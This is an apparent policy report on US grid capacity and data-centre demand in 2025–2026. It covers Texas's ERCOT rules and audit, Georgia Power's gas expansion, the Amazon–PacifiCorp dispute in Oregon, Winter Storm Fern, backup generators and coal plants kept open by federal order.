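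The disclosure rule doesn't cover duplicate requests in other states. The $100,000 study fee won't deter them either, because it is trivial for a project that costs billions. Batch Zero's security requirement is a better test of a developer's commitment, because it requires $30 million for 600 MW.

Large loads that connect from 2026 must also have equipment for cutting their supply when ERCOT orders blackouts. ERCOT can therefore disconnect data centres to spare homes, or have them switch to their backup generators. ERCOT's reserve margin already counts these possible cuts, so a high margin gives households some protection but does not mean that Texas will have enough electricity for the data centres.

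The law also covers data centres that connect beside an existing power plant and use its output. ERCOT and the commission review these arrangements to make sure the plant can still serve other customers in an emergency. Data centres with newly built plants do not face the same review, which gives developers a reason to bring their own generation.

The state has carried out the law in stages. Utility Dive reported that commission staff were writing the law's rules in several proceedings. By May 2026 the commission had a rule on load forecasts, though ERCOT was already asking to depart from it. The commission had also approved two arrangements with existing plants, with conditions. In April ERCOT was still developing the software to send cut-off orders to large loads.

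On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data-centre connections until the state had audited the projects. He wrote that some data centres had failed to answer a state survey about water and power use, and that projects breaking the requirements "must be denied connection", according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects totalling about 200 GW, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026).

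ERCOT aims to report the results of the governor's data-centre audit on December 10, 2026, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm BNEF that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data-centre demand and cost projects up to $15 billion. ERCOT has kept its April 9, 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero results but does not yet know whether it can meet it, according to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). The audit also delays the new load forecast, and perhaps the December report on reserves. In the short term, state procedures are holding back Texas data centres more than any shortage of power plants.

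### Full lines in far west Texas

The statewide surplus is little help in far west Texas, where oil and gas production in the Permian Basin has increased demand faster than companies have built transmission lines. The area has plenty of solar power by day, but on calm nights it depends on imports. ERCOT (2026) warned in February that it might have to black out some local customers on such nights, especially if lines or gas plants were out of service. It now requires utilities in the affected counties to assume zero solar output when they study new large loads.

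Some remedies are cheap. ERCOT has raised the limits on how much power some lines can carry at night, because lines can safely carry more when the sun is not heating them. It also lets companies take lines out of service for upgrades during the day and restore them overnight, according to ERCOT's *Far West Load Growth and Transmission Timing Issues* (2026).

ERCOT's board has also approved a rule for paying for extra capacity in areas where transmission lines are late and the market can't respond in time. ERCOT would have to notify the state commission before signing a contract, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). This is a significant exception to the energy-only design. A high local price can lead customers to use less, but it can't bring in more power over a full line, and a new plant may take too long to build in an emergency.

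The lasting solution is new 765-kilovolt lines, part of a $33 billion plan that has angered ranchers and other landowners. Three routes from central to west Texas would need about 1,200 miles of line. Woody Rickerson, ERCOT's chief operating officer, told the commission in August that the west could have rolling blackouts within five years without more lines, according to Webb's *Power crunch puts West Texas at risk of rolling blackouts* (2026). Lawmakers had asked the commission to pause its approvals. Pausing both lines and data centres could also hold back other industries that need power, according to experts in Cobler's *Texas’ data center, transmission line pauses could be risky* (2026).

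ERCOT's monthly estimates of emergency risk leave out these import limits, so the risk around Midland or Odessa can be serious even when the statewide figure is low. Some developers elsewhere in west Texas, including at Abilene, have built their own gas plants.

### Dark, calm hours

ERCOT's recent monthly figures do not show a particularly high risk of an emergency in winter. The highest chance for February 2026 was 1.1%, at 8 a.m. For November, when many gas and coal plants are out for maintenance, it was 3.4%, at 7 p.m. All of these figures are well below the 10% that ERCOT considers elevated.

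The November forecast shows how much depends on wind. ERCOT reported a reserve margin of 65.2% for that hour, but the calculation leaves out 22.1 GW of gas, coal and nuclear capacity that it expected to be unavailable. Subtracting that capacity reduces the margin to about 28%. With typical wind of 16.7 GW, ERCOT would have 14.3 GW left for reserves. In the calmest 5% of cases, wind supplies less than 4.5 GW:

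14.3 GW − (16.7 GW − 4.5 GW) = 2.1 GW

That is below the 2.5 GW at which ERCOT expects to declare an emergency. ERCOT could then call on another 2.6 GW from agreed demand cuts and similar measures.

Batteries can help a great deal on a calm autumn evening, which may last only a few hours, but a winter storm is harder to cover. According to The Cannon Online's *Forecasting the Future of the ERCOT Grid, Part 1*, wind output averaged about 7 GW for a full day during the storm of January 2026. That is roughly 10 GW below the typical November figure. Over a 14-hour night, a 10 GW gap is 140 gigawatt-hours. The batteries added before summer 2026 can run at full power for about 2.1 hours. If the whole 21 GW fleet could do the same, it would hold about 45 gigawatt-hours, less than a third of that gap. In January the batteries had enough charge to cover the morning peak, partly because demand was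 5 GW below the winter record.

Data centres make this problem worse because they draw power all night. Each additional gigawatt of load adds 14 gigawatt-hours of demand over the same winter night, and new solar farms can't help meet it until morning. Long winter nights therefore limit growth more than ERCOT's monthly percentages indicate, and Texas will need more gas plants, batteries that can discharge for longer, or large cuts in demand to get through them.

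Goldman expects the Texas market to tighten slightly through 2027, which fits the surplus of 2025 and the slow growth in actual data-centre demand. NERC's high-risk rating from 2029 depends on much faster growth, which Batch Zero could slow by giving projects smaller yearly allowances than they requested. NERC's estimate of 3.6 hours of shortage in 2029 could prove too low if the allowances are generous and the new gas plants are late. With strict allowances, Texas would avoid most of that risk by making data centres wait.

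## Georgia and the Pacific Northwest: utilities that plan without an auction

Georgia and the Pacific Northwest have no capacity auction, so the best evidence of a shortage comes from utilities' plans, state commissions' rulings and disputes with customers waiting for power. In December 2025 Georgia's regulators let the state's main utility add nearly 10 GW of capacity, mostly for data centres, even though some of the customers had not yet signed contracts. Two months earlier, Amazon had complained to Oregon's regulators that a utility was not supplying the power it had promised to new data centres.

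### How Georgia Power gets a plant approved

Georgia Power is the state's largest electricity supplier. Households can't switch to another company, so an elected five-member commission sets the prices and decides which plants customers will pay for. But Georgia law lets a large new customer choose once between Georgia Power and a nearby co-operative or city utility. Georgia Power therefore has a reason to secure capacity before a data-centre developer asks for it.

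Every three years Georgia Power forecasts demand for the next 20 years and proposes a plan for meeting it. In 2025 the Georgia Public Service Commission approved a plan for at least 6,000 MW of new capacity between 2029 and 2031, plus another 2,500 MW if the company could show the need. The company then invited bids, and on July 30 it asked the commission to certify 9,885 MW. By certifying capacity, the commission accepts that it is necessary and lets the company recover its cost. The request was 16% more than the plan's upper limit, though it also covered demand in 2028.

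Suppose a plant costs $1 billion, the commission spreads customers' repayment over 40 years, and the utility may earn a profit of 8% a year on the unpaid balance. In the first year customers owe:

$1 billion / 40 + 8% × $1 billion = $105 million

They also pay for fuel. If new data centres buy all the plant's output at a price that covers these costs, other customers pay nothing extra. If only half the data centres arrive, about $52 million is left uncovered, and the commission must decide whether other customers or the utility's shareholders pay it.

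The two newest reactors at Georgia's Vogtle nuclear plant opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. Georgia Power's customers are paying for most of the company's share of the cost.

### The vote on 9,885 MW

The commission staff who argue the public's case at hearings objected to the request, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025). They argued that Georgia Power had not signed contracts with all the data centres it expected to serve, so the new plants could become stranded assets, which are not needed but still have to be paid for.

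Data centres accounted for about 90% of the request, according to *Georgia Commission OKs Largest-Ever Energy Request Dominated by Speculated Data Centers* by NRDC, an environmental group critical of the plan. NRDC notes that the staff first recommended approving only about 3 GW, with the rest to follow if data centres made firm commitments. St. John (2025) reported in *Georgia’s Lame-Duck Utility Commission OKs Massive, Pricey Gas Buildout* that Georgia Power had also just lowered its own forecast of data-centre demand.

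The staff then reached a settlement with the company, and on December 19 the commission voted 5–0 to approve the full amount. Most of the new capacity will run on gas, according to Tomich's *PSC approves huge electricity addition for utility Georgia Power* (2025). A summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power’s Major Generation Expansion*, puts construction at $16.5 billion and the total that customers could pay over the decades at $50 billion to $60 billion.

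The case for approving gas plants early is that they take longer to build than data centres, so a utility that waits for signed contracts will often have power ready too late. Under the staff's first proposal, data centres beyond the first 3 GW might have had to wait for power, but other customers would not have risked paying for nearly 7 GW of idle plants.

Goldman Sachs's forecast of only slight tightening in Georgia runs to 2027, so it must rest mainly on approvals made before the December vote. The plants approved in that vote could keep supply ahead of demand into the early 2030s if they open on time.

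### Who pays if the data centres do not come

Georgia protects existing customers in several ways. Since January 2025 a commission rule has let Georgia Power set special terms for new customers above 100 MW, such as longer contracts and minimum payments. A data centre on these terms pays for the capacity reserved for it even if it uses less. The rule doesn't protect existing customers if the data centre never signs a contract, or if it goes bankrupt.

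Georgia Power's base rates are already frozen until the end of 2028. Under the December settlement, the company agreed to cover the cost itself in 2029, 2030 and 2031 if the expected customers do not appear. It must also design its 2028 rate request so that revenue from large customers provides at least $556 million a year in benefits to other customers, according to Discover Walker's *Georgia PSC Approves Georgia Power Expansion Plan Amid Focus on Customer Costs*.

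Georgia Power's *Georgia PSC approves plan to deliver savings for electric customers* (2025) presents this as saving a typical household about $102 a year, or $8.50 a month. The commission uses the more careful phrase "downward pressure". A household's bill can still rise if other costs go up by more than $8.50 a month.

The guarantee lasts three years, but customers will be paying for the plants for decades. SELC, an environmental law group that opposed the plan, argues on similar grounds in *PSC unanimously votes to approve Georgia Power's data center plan* (2025) that the protections are insufficient, because the plants and their costs will remain if the forecast is wrong. The commission replies that it has ample time to change or reverse its certification if the contracts don't materialise.

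That power is most useful before Georgia Power has spent much money. Cancelling a half-built plant saves only the money not yet spent, and the company would probably ask customers to pay for what it had already spent. If the expected demand still hasn't appeared in 2028, the commission could save a good deal on plants due in 2031 but little on those due in 2029. After 2031, commissioners would have to divide any remaining loss between customers and shareholders.

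### A new commission and a very large customer

Democrats will hold three of the commission's five seats from January 2027. Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson unseated two Republicans in November 2025, but the old commission voted on the plants days before they took office. In November 2026 Hubbard kept his seat and Shelia Edwards won another (Swartz 2026, *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*). Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power's data center gas* reports that the Democrats intend to challenge the gas expansion.

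A new contract may make the plants harder to cancel. In August 2026 Georgia Power announced that it would supply an OpenAI data centre in Savannah needing about 3,200 MW (Sanders, 2026, *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*). With a 15% reserve, the data centre would take up 3,680 MW, or 37% of the capacity the commission approved.

If the forecast behind the December vote already allowed for a project of this size, much of the risk of stranded plants has gone. If not, Georgia may need still more capacity. But Tim Echols, one of the commissioners voted out in 2025, said after the December vote that it had "resolved our power needs until 2031".

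Georgia Power says the OpenAI contract will save a typical customer $15 a month. Data centres can lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed cost of existing plants and lines. But new plants usually cost more than old ones that customers have partly paid off, so OpenAI has to cover that difference before other customers save money. The published contract was entirely redacted, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026), so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI pays enough. They also can't see the minimum payments or the contract's length, which would determine who pays if OpenAI uses less power than planned.

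### Water, cold and full lines in the Northwest

Dams supply roughly half of the Pacific Northwest's electricity. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, sells the output of the federal dams and runs about three-quarters of the region's high-voltage lines. Dozens of private and public utilities serve customers, and each makes its own plans.

Water limits a dam's output as much as its turbines do. Suppose a group of dams has 1,000 MW of turbines and enough water in a cold week to average 500 MW. The operators can hold water back at night and run at full power for 12 hours a day, which is ideal for covering short peaks. A 200 MW data centre that runs day and night would use 20% of the turbines' capacity but 40% of the water:

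200 MW × 24 hours = 4,800 MWh, out of 500 MW × 24 hours = 12,000 MWh

In a dry year, when the water can generate an average of only 400 MW, the data centre would use half of that output. The region can therefore have plenty of turbines and still run short of electricity during a cold spell of several days.

Demand peaks in winter because many homes use electric heating. Much of the region's water is then mountain snow, which melts into the rivers in spring and early summer. Reservoirs on the Columbia River system hold less than half of an average year's flow, so operators can save only part of the melt for the next winter. When a warm winter leaves little snow, the rivers run low in summer, when people use air conditioning. Drought also affects many dams at once. In the year to September 2023, hydropower in the western states fell to its lowest level since 2001, according to federal statistics.

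Forecasts for 2030 differ widely. NERC projects a winter margin just above its guideline but rates the region at high risk from 2029. In a 2025 study for the region's utilities, the consultancy E3 projected a gap of about 9 GW by 2030. That gap is the supply or savings utilities still had to find, not a forecast of blackouts. The two estimates probably also assume different amounts of power from dams and imports during a dry, cold week. Supply in 2026 has been slightly higher than planned because a federal order stopped the Centralia coal plant in Washington from closing at the end of 2025.

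The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, which represents four states, produces the closest thing to a regional plan. It took comments on a draft of its ninth plan until October 16, 2026 (Megaw, 2026, *Oregon and Washington Residents Have Until Friday to Comment on Plan*). The plan guides Bonneville but can't force other utilities to build anything.

### Amazon's complaint against PacifiCorp

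On October 30, 2025, Amazon's data-centre subsidiary filed a complaint against PacifiCorp, a private utility, over four campuses in eastern Oregon (Oregon Public Utility Commission, *Amazon Data Services, Inc. v. PacifiCorp, dba Pacific Power*, 2025). PacifiCorp (2025) denied the claims on December 19 and made several of its own.

| Campus | First study agreement | Supply contract | Amazon's account | PacifiCorp's account |
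|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | June 2021 | July 2022 | Much less power than promised | Has supplied all the power Amazon required |
| Litespeed | June 2021 | May 2023 | No power by October 2025 | Temporary supply since then; full service about 15 months late |
| Pivot | August 2021 | None | PacifiCorp refuses to offer a separate contract | Willing to negotiate |
| Gray | October 2022 | None | PacifiCorp refuses to offer a separate contract | Willing to negotiate |

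The companies have redacted the megawatt figures in the public filings. PacifiCorp says each campus meets the 20 MW threshold in a new Oregon law, but the actual figures must be much higher, because PacifiCorp expects the electrical infrastructure for all four to cost billions of dollars.

Litespeed is late because several parties have to finish work before the campus can get full power. PacifiCorp needed land for a substation and the right to run lines across private property. Negotiations lasted from May 2023 to February 2025 because one landowner held nearly all of the property. Amazon had to level the site for another substation and did not hand it over until March 18, 2025. Portland General Electric, a neighbouring utility, must expand one of its substations, and PacifiCorp's latest date for full service depends on that work.

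Amazon also wants a backup supply, which requires PacifiCorp to build another substation and a 30-mile, 500-kilovolt line, and Idaho Power to complete a separate 500-kilovolt line between Oregon and Idaho.

PacifiCorp argues that Amazon and Portland General Electric caused the delay, but it also says its project schedules showed a later date from June 2023, a month after it signed the contract. The promised date was probably unrealistic from the start, well before Amazon was late with the site. None of these steps involves a power plant, but PacifiCorp says it may also need to pay for new generation, so finishing the lines might not be enough.

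Amazon and PacifiCorp disagree about whether there is a power shortage at Specialized. Amazon says PacifiCorp has failed to deliver the contracted amount since January 2025, forcing Amazon to restrict operations. PacifiCorp says Amazon never used its full allowance in 2024 or 2025 and never asked for more. Both could be partly right, because a company may not install servers that it doubts it can power, and its low electricity use would then look like low demand. PacifiCorp concedes that it needs another substation and line to supply the full amount in later years.

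The dispute is also about a tax charge. When a customer pays for a new line, the utility owes income tax on the payment. In April 2024 PacifiCorp began adding 32.6% to customers' payments for projects of $20 million or more. Amazon refuses to pay this because it signed both supply contracts before the policy existed.

Amazon can't buy from another utility, because PacifiCorp has the exclusive right to serve the area. Amazon asked the commission either to enforce the contracts or to reassign the sites to a utility willing to supply them. In a separate motion, PacifiCorp argued that the commission has no legal power to reassign the sites. The commission does not appear to have published a ruling or a settlement by early December 2026, more than five years after the first agreements.

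### Oregon's rules for new data centres

Oregon's POWER Act, which took effect in June 2025, requires large data centres to sign contracts that keep their costs off other customers' bills. PacifiCorp wants the commission to apply the act to all four Amazon campuses. Amazon replies that PacifiCorp failed to meet its obligations well before the law existed.

PacifiCorp also wants Amazon to pay for enough clean power to run the campuses. Oregon requires the utility to cut its emissions to 80% below their 2010 to 2012 average by 2030. That baseline predates the data centres, so any emissions from supplying Amazon would add to the cuts that PacifiCorp has to make elsewhere. The state also bars new gas plants within its borders, so its utilities can't respond to data-centre demand as Georgia Power has.

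The commission has since put the POWER Act into practice. In May 2026 it created a separate customer class for large data centres served by Portland General Electric. These data centres can start taking power only when enough clean energy is available, and they must pay for infrastructure they leave unused (Oregon Public Utility Commission, *Oregon PUC Approves New Rate Structure To Protect Customers*, 2026). In July the commission raised rates for the utility's data centres and other large users by 29.7% (Samayoa, *Oregon approves PGE’s 29.7% rate hike for data centers under landmark law*, 2026).

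Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC Approves Framework To Protect Customers From Future Data Center Costs* (2026) describes similar rules for PacifiCorp's territory, approved in November. Future data centres will pay the cost of serving them under individual agreements. Very large ones will also pay a surcharge of one cent per kilowatt-hour to fund energy savings and help for poorer customers. For a data centre that draws a steady 100 MW, the surcharge comes to:

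100,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.01 = $8.8 million a year

That is small compared with the cost of the site, and it matters less to an AI company than the date power arrives. The framework does not resolve Amazon's complaint, though it adopts PacifiCorp's general position that data centres should pay the costs of serving them.

Georgia and Oregon both promise to protect households, but they handle an uncertain forecast differently. If only half of the expected data centres arrive, Georgia may have several gigawatts of idle plants, which its customers could pay for after the guarantee ends, while Oregon would have few. If all the data centres arrive, Georgia can serve them sooner, because those in Oregon must wait for clean power and new lines. Georgia's new commissioners could move closer to Oregon's approach by reviving their staff's proposal to tie further plants to signed contracts, but data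 centres would then wait longer for power.

In October 2026 Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, added another delay by ordering state regulators to pause air and water permits for new or expanding data centres until July 2027. Nearly two-thirds of likely voters favoured a temporary ban, according to a poll reported in OPB's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026). The city of Umatilla and the surrounding county asked a court on November 11 to lift the pause, saying it threatened more than $1.2 billion of investment, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026). Regulators are still preparing draft permits and stop only when a draft is ready for public comment, so projects at an early stage may lose less than nine months.

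## The winter storm of January 2026: prices and reserves under stress

Winter Storm Fern brought snow, ice and severe cold to the eastern two-thirds of the US from January 23 to 27, 2026. A second storm followed within a week, and New England stayed unusually cold until February 10. Grid operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts, including two at level 3, the last stage before rotating blackouts. According to NERC's president (Robb 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*), they never had to cut off customers for lack of generation. About a million people still lost power, mostly in Louisiana, Mississippi, Arkansas and Tennessee, because ice brought down trees and local lines.

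### Forecast and actual peaks

On January 27, PJM forecast peaks of 144.4, 145.3 and 148.0 GW for the next three days, all above its winter record of 143.7 GW, according to PA Environment Daily's *PJM Continues Cold Weather Operations, Projects Breaking Winter Peak Demand Record* (2026). Demand peaked at 140.0 GW, on January 29. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) attributes the error to temperatures about 5°F warmer than forecast and to closed schools and offices.

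| Grid | Forecast peak | Actual peak | Main strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 148.0 GW | 140.0 GW | Gas supply, plant failures, full lines to the east |
| Texas | 84.5 GW | about 75.6 GW | Iced wind turbines, a local line overload |
| New York | 24.2 GW | 24.3 GW | Gas supply |
| New England | just under 20.2 GW | 20.2 GW | Gas supply, shrinking oil stocks |

The New York and New England forecasts date from before the season and are for a normal winter, while PJM and ERCOT made theirs for the storm itself.

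ERCOT has given two explanations for the 9 GW gap in Texas. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), published the day after the coldest mornings, attributes it to cloud cover that kept some areas warmer and to school and business closures. In a later analysis, ERCOT (2026) estimated that large customers had cut their use by almost 9 GW. Adding those cuts back gives a peak of 84.6 GW, almost exactly the forecast, so the cuts would account for almost the whole gap without any effect from the weather or closures. Oil and gas sites cut 4.2 GW, cryptocurrency miners 4.1 GW and data centres only 170 MW.

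### Failed plants and scarce gas

PJM had an average of 24.3 GW of plants out of service between January 23 and 31, or 13.3% of the fleet. RTO Insider gives an average of 18 to 19 GW, compared with the 15.9 GW PJM had expected. The 24.3 GW figure probably includes planned maintenance. Fuel problems, freezing and equipment faults contributed to the outages.

Goggin (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation*, calculated that 18% of PJM's coal capacity, 12% of its gas capacity and 7% of its wind capacity were out at the peak. The analysis was published by the Niskanen Center, which campaigns for more transmission. Goggin also found that gas plants in PJM, MISO and the central plains produced only 69% of their accredited capacity, but this is a poor measure of how much gas capacity failed. In MISO, wind farms produced almost 15 GW more than their accredited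 capacity, so many gas plants were probably idle because the grid did not need them.

Gas was scarce because homes were burning it for heating when power plants needed it. Pipeline operators enforced their contracts strictly, and local gas companies cut off 1.5 GW of PJM's plants. Gas production held up better than in earlier storms, falling by about 5% in Appalachia, compared with 30% during Winter Storm Elliott in 2022. Nationally, gas from storage met 30% of demand over ten days, according to Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri*.

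Gas is also hard to buy at short notice over a weekend. PJM had to decide by 9 a.m. on Friday, January 23, which gas plants it would need from Saturday morning to Tuesday morning. On Saturday evening it held back about 5 GW of oil-fired turbines that had fuel for 32 hours or less, to save that fuel in case the cold lasted.

The Northeast relied even more on oil. Limited gas supplies forced some New York plants out of service, and oil supplied 28% of the state's power in the peak hour on February 7, according to NYISO (2026), the state's grid operator. New England burned about half of its stored oil in late January and early February. For several days all of its gas-fired generation depended on imported liquefied natural gas, Power Magazine reported. ISO New England's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026) puts the average temperature over the 19 cold days at about 15°F, or 11°F below normal. The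 region had enough plants, but a longer cold spell could have left some of them without fuel.

### Power moved between regions

The cold moved from west to east, so regions could help one another at different times. Strong winds let the central plains export as much as 3.5 GW, according to RTO Insider. On January 24 PJM sold MISO up to 3 GW of emergency power in the morning and up to 2 GW in the evening. A week later it sent 400 MW to a South Carolina utility for almost two days.

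MISO reached a level 2 alert. Goggin argues that it still had several steps left before blackouts, including emergency purchases from its neighbours. But PJM's records show that MISO had already made such purchases.

Within PJM, the transmission lines from west to east reached their limits. Because of this constraint, rather than a region-wide shortage of generation, PJM called on customers around Baltimore and Washington and in Virginia on January 25 to cut their demand, as they had agreed to do. Goggin estimates that another gigawatt of transmission capacity between regions would have saved $15 million to $89 million over 12 days, depending on the route.

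### How much of the price was fuel

Gas prices rose above $100 per million British thermal units (MMBtu) at many eastern trading points and approached $300 in New York and New England. Goggin puts this at 30 to 90 times the 2025 average. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 MMBtu to make one megawatt-hour, so its fuel cost at $100 is:

7 × $100 = $700 per MWh

At last year's average price, the same fuel would have cost about $23. A less efficient turbine that burns 10 MMBtu would have needed $1,000 for fuel. With gas at $300, even the efficient plant would have needed $2,100, so plants that could burn oil switched to it. January was the most expensive month in the history of New England's market, according to the Acadia Center, an environmental group.

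PJM's average price peaked at $2,315 per MWh. Gas at $100 accounts for less than half of that, and the rest must have come from more expensive gas, congested lines and reserve shortages. On January 25, 14 of PJM's 18 active line limits reached the $2,000 penalty that its pricing software applies when it cannot relieve an overload. Prices that day were $400 to $700 in parts of the region but negative in Illinois, where there was more wind power than the lines could carry, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *‘Real Questions About Winter Performance’ as Cold Triggers Power Plant Outages* (2026).

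Reserve shortages raised prices only briefly. PJM lists four five-minute intervals in which it was short of reserves. It values each type of missing reserve at up to $850 per MWh, and at 5:40 a.m. on January 24 it was short of two types, so the reserve price reached $1,700 per MWh. PJM had begun its emergency sale to MISO ten minutes earlier, which probably contributed to the shortage.

No grid operator appears to have published a split between fuel and scarce capacity, but PJM's figures allow a rough estimate. They imply that energy cost about $8 billion from January 24 to February 1, or very roughly $300 per MWh. Suppose the four shortages had each added $1,700 to the price of all power in the region:

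1/3 hour × 130,000 MW × $1,700 = $74 million

That is less than 1% of the total. The true share is higher, because prices also rise when capacity is tight but reserves have not yet run short. Still, with gas at only $43 per MMBtu, an efficient plant would need $300 per MWh to cover its fuel, so fuel alone could explain the average price over the nine days.

Customers also paid $798 million in uplift, a charge that covers the shortfall when PJM orders a plant to run and the market price does not cover its costs. Gas plants received about 99% of it. The largest daily amount, $203 million, was for January 27. Five days earlier, PJM had forecast a peak of 147.3 GW for that morning, but the actual hourly peak was 136.4 GW. Utilities and other buyers had bought 137.2 GW in advance, so they predicted demand much better than PJM did. Some of the uplift therefore paid for plants that PJM turned out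 not to need.

### What a price spike reveals about capacity

A high hourly price shows that the last megawatt-hour was expensive to supply, but not whether the region lacked power plants, fuel or lines. PJM was short of reserves on January 24 even though its peak demand that day was about 10 GW below the winter record.

When gas at $100 sets a power price of $700, an efficient gas plant earns nothing above its fuel cost. A nuclear plant or a wind farm keeps nearly all of the $700, and a plant with cheap oil in its tank keeps much of it. Fern's high prices therefore benefited fuel storage, plants that don't burn gas, and lines between regions. Another gas plant on the same full pipeline would have earned little and might have made gas scarcer.

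An investor also needs to know how often such weather will return over the next 20 years, and one storm is weak evidence of that. For planners, the most useful lesson from Fern is probably that a lack of fuel can cause a winter power shortage even when plants are ready to run.

### Fewer failures, but a near miss

In their joint review, published in September 2026, FERC and NERC found no significant disruption to the electricity or gas systems. They credited better preparation, new cold-weather standards and federal emergency orders. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reported that power transfers between regions were also key.

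Most of the improvement had come by the previous winter. Unplanned outages across the eastern grid peaked at 90.5 GW during Elliott, when operators cut off 5.4 GW of demand. In January 2025 they peaked at 71.0 GW, a figure that also includes Texas. FERC and NERC describe the 2026 outages as comparable to those of January 2025. Milder weather may also have helped. PJM's lowest average wind-adjusted temperature was 0°F during Fern, compared with −7°F during Elliott.

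Robb called Fern a "near-miss event" and warned that a larger, colder or longer storm could have ended very differently. PJM's outage rate implies a fleet of about 183 GW, or roughly 159 GW after average outages. That was 19 GW above the actual peak but only 11 GW above the forecast peak of 148 GW. Exports, reserves, and wind and solar farms producing below their rated output would have taken up much of either margin. At an outage rate of 20%, PJM would have had 146 GW, too little to meet the forecast peak without help.

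Some of the supply also depended on emergency permission from the Department of Energy for PJM's plants to exceed their pollution limits. Under it, 39 generating units with 5.2 GW of capacity exceeded their limits for a total of 1,035 hours. In November 2026 NERC found most generators prepared for the next winter, though Robb still saw "serious reliability risks" (Walton, 2026, *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain*).

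### Backup generators at data centres

Data centres keep generators, usually diesel, in case the grid fails. On January 22 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked grid operators to prepare to use them. The Department of Energy estimated that data centres and other large sites had more than 35 GW of unused backup generation nationwide. On January 24 it authorised ERCOT to call on these generators, and two days later it extended the permission to PJM and the Carolina utility Duke Energy.

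The 35 GW figure overstates how much help a grid operator could get. Backup generators usually supply only their own site, as Luke and Harrison, two scholars of the industry, explain, so they help the grid by reducing the power the site draws from it. A data centre that has 150 MW of generators but is using 90 MW can therefore free only 90 MW. Goldman Sachs puts the 2025 demand of all American data centres at 31 GW, and many of those centres are far from any one shortage.

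ERCOT never used its permission. Utility Dive reported that PJM said on January 29 it did not expect to use its own. PJM's list of emergency steps up to February 2 does not include any use of it. Duke does not appear to have published a figure.

The main limit was that the orders allowed this only as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 alert, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). PJM (2026) had asked for authority to act only after using its other tools. The procedure was also new, and PJM sent its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) to generator owners three days after the federal order.

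The federal orders could also expose people near the generators to dangerous emissions, because they put reliability ahead of air-pollution rules, according to *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026). Virginia normally lets generators without modern emission controls run only in emergencies, for up to 500 hours (Inside Climate News, *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*).

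### The July heat wave

PJM came closer to using the generators in summer. On June 30 the Energy Department renewed PJM's authority to use them ahead of a heat wave, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). The department wrote in a later order that conditions at the time had "nearly compelled" PJM to call on them.

Demand reached a record of about 168 GW in early July, according to SmartestEnergy's *PJMs Capacity Backstop Plan Reflects a New Reality for Power Markets*. That was 28 GW above the peak during Fern and slightly above the typical-weather forecast PJM used in its auction for 2028/29. The heat wave tested generating capacity more directly than the winter storm did, because power plants do not compete with home heating for gas in July.

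Later that month a fault on the transmission network in northern Virginia led data centres drawing about 3.8 GW to switch to backup power. Data centres can evidently leave the grid in large numbers, and 3.8 GW is more than half of PJM's capacity shortfall for 2028/29. But this switch was unplanned, and a sudden drop in demand can destabilise a grid. Operators would need to co-ordinate the timing of such switches to use backup generators safely in a shortage.

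## Coal plants kept open by federal order

Since May 2025 the Energy Department has also used its emergency powers to order seven old power plants, six of which burn coal, to stay available past their planned closing dates. Together they have about 4.7 GW of rated capacity. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled the first of these orders unlawful, but the department has issued more since then.

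American coal plants had about 172 GW of capacity at the end of 2024. At that point, their owners planned to close 8.1 GW during 2025, according to the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency. In July 2025 the Energy Department counted 71 GW of coal capacity due to close by 2030.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) credits the administration with saving more than 17 GW of coal capacity in 2025. That is more than twice what owners had planned to close that year, so it must include plants with later closing dates. The orders in force at the end of 2025 covered only about 3.5 GW of coal, so owners must have delayed closing roughly four-fifths of the total without an order. Georgia Power, for example, won approval in 2025 to keep running coal units it had planned to close.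 If all 17 GW came off the department's list, about 54 GW would remain, minus whatever has closed since.

### Why owners were closing coal plants

Shale drilling made natural gas cheap after about 2008, and gas plants, wind farms and solar panels undercut coal plants in more and more hours of the year. Suppose staff and repairs at an old coal plant cost $80,000 per megawatt a year, and the plant earns $10 per MWh above its fuel cost. It must run for 8,000 of the year's 8,760 hours to break even. If competition from cheaper plants cuts its running time to 4,000 hours, the owner needs another $40,000 per megawatt a year, or about $110 per megawatt-day, from selling capacity. The plant would lose money at MISO's 2024 price of $30 per megawatt-day and make a good profit at PJM's current $325, which helps explain why some owners have changed their minds about closing.

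Some owners also faced the cost of new pollution controls, or state laws against coal. Washington State required the Centralia plant to stop burning coal by the end of 2025.

### The emergency power

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935 lets the Energy Department order a plant to generate power during a war or an emergency. The emergency can result from a sudden increase in demand, from a shortage of electricity, power plants, fuel or water, or from "other causes". An order that conflicts with environmental law can last for only 90 days, but the department can renew it.

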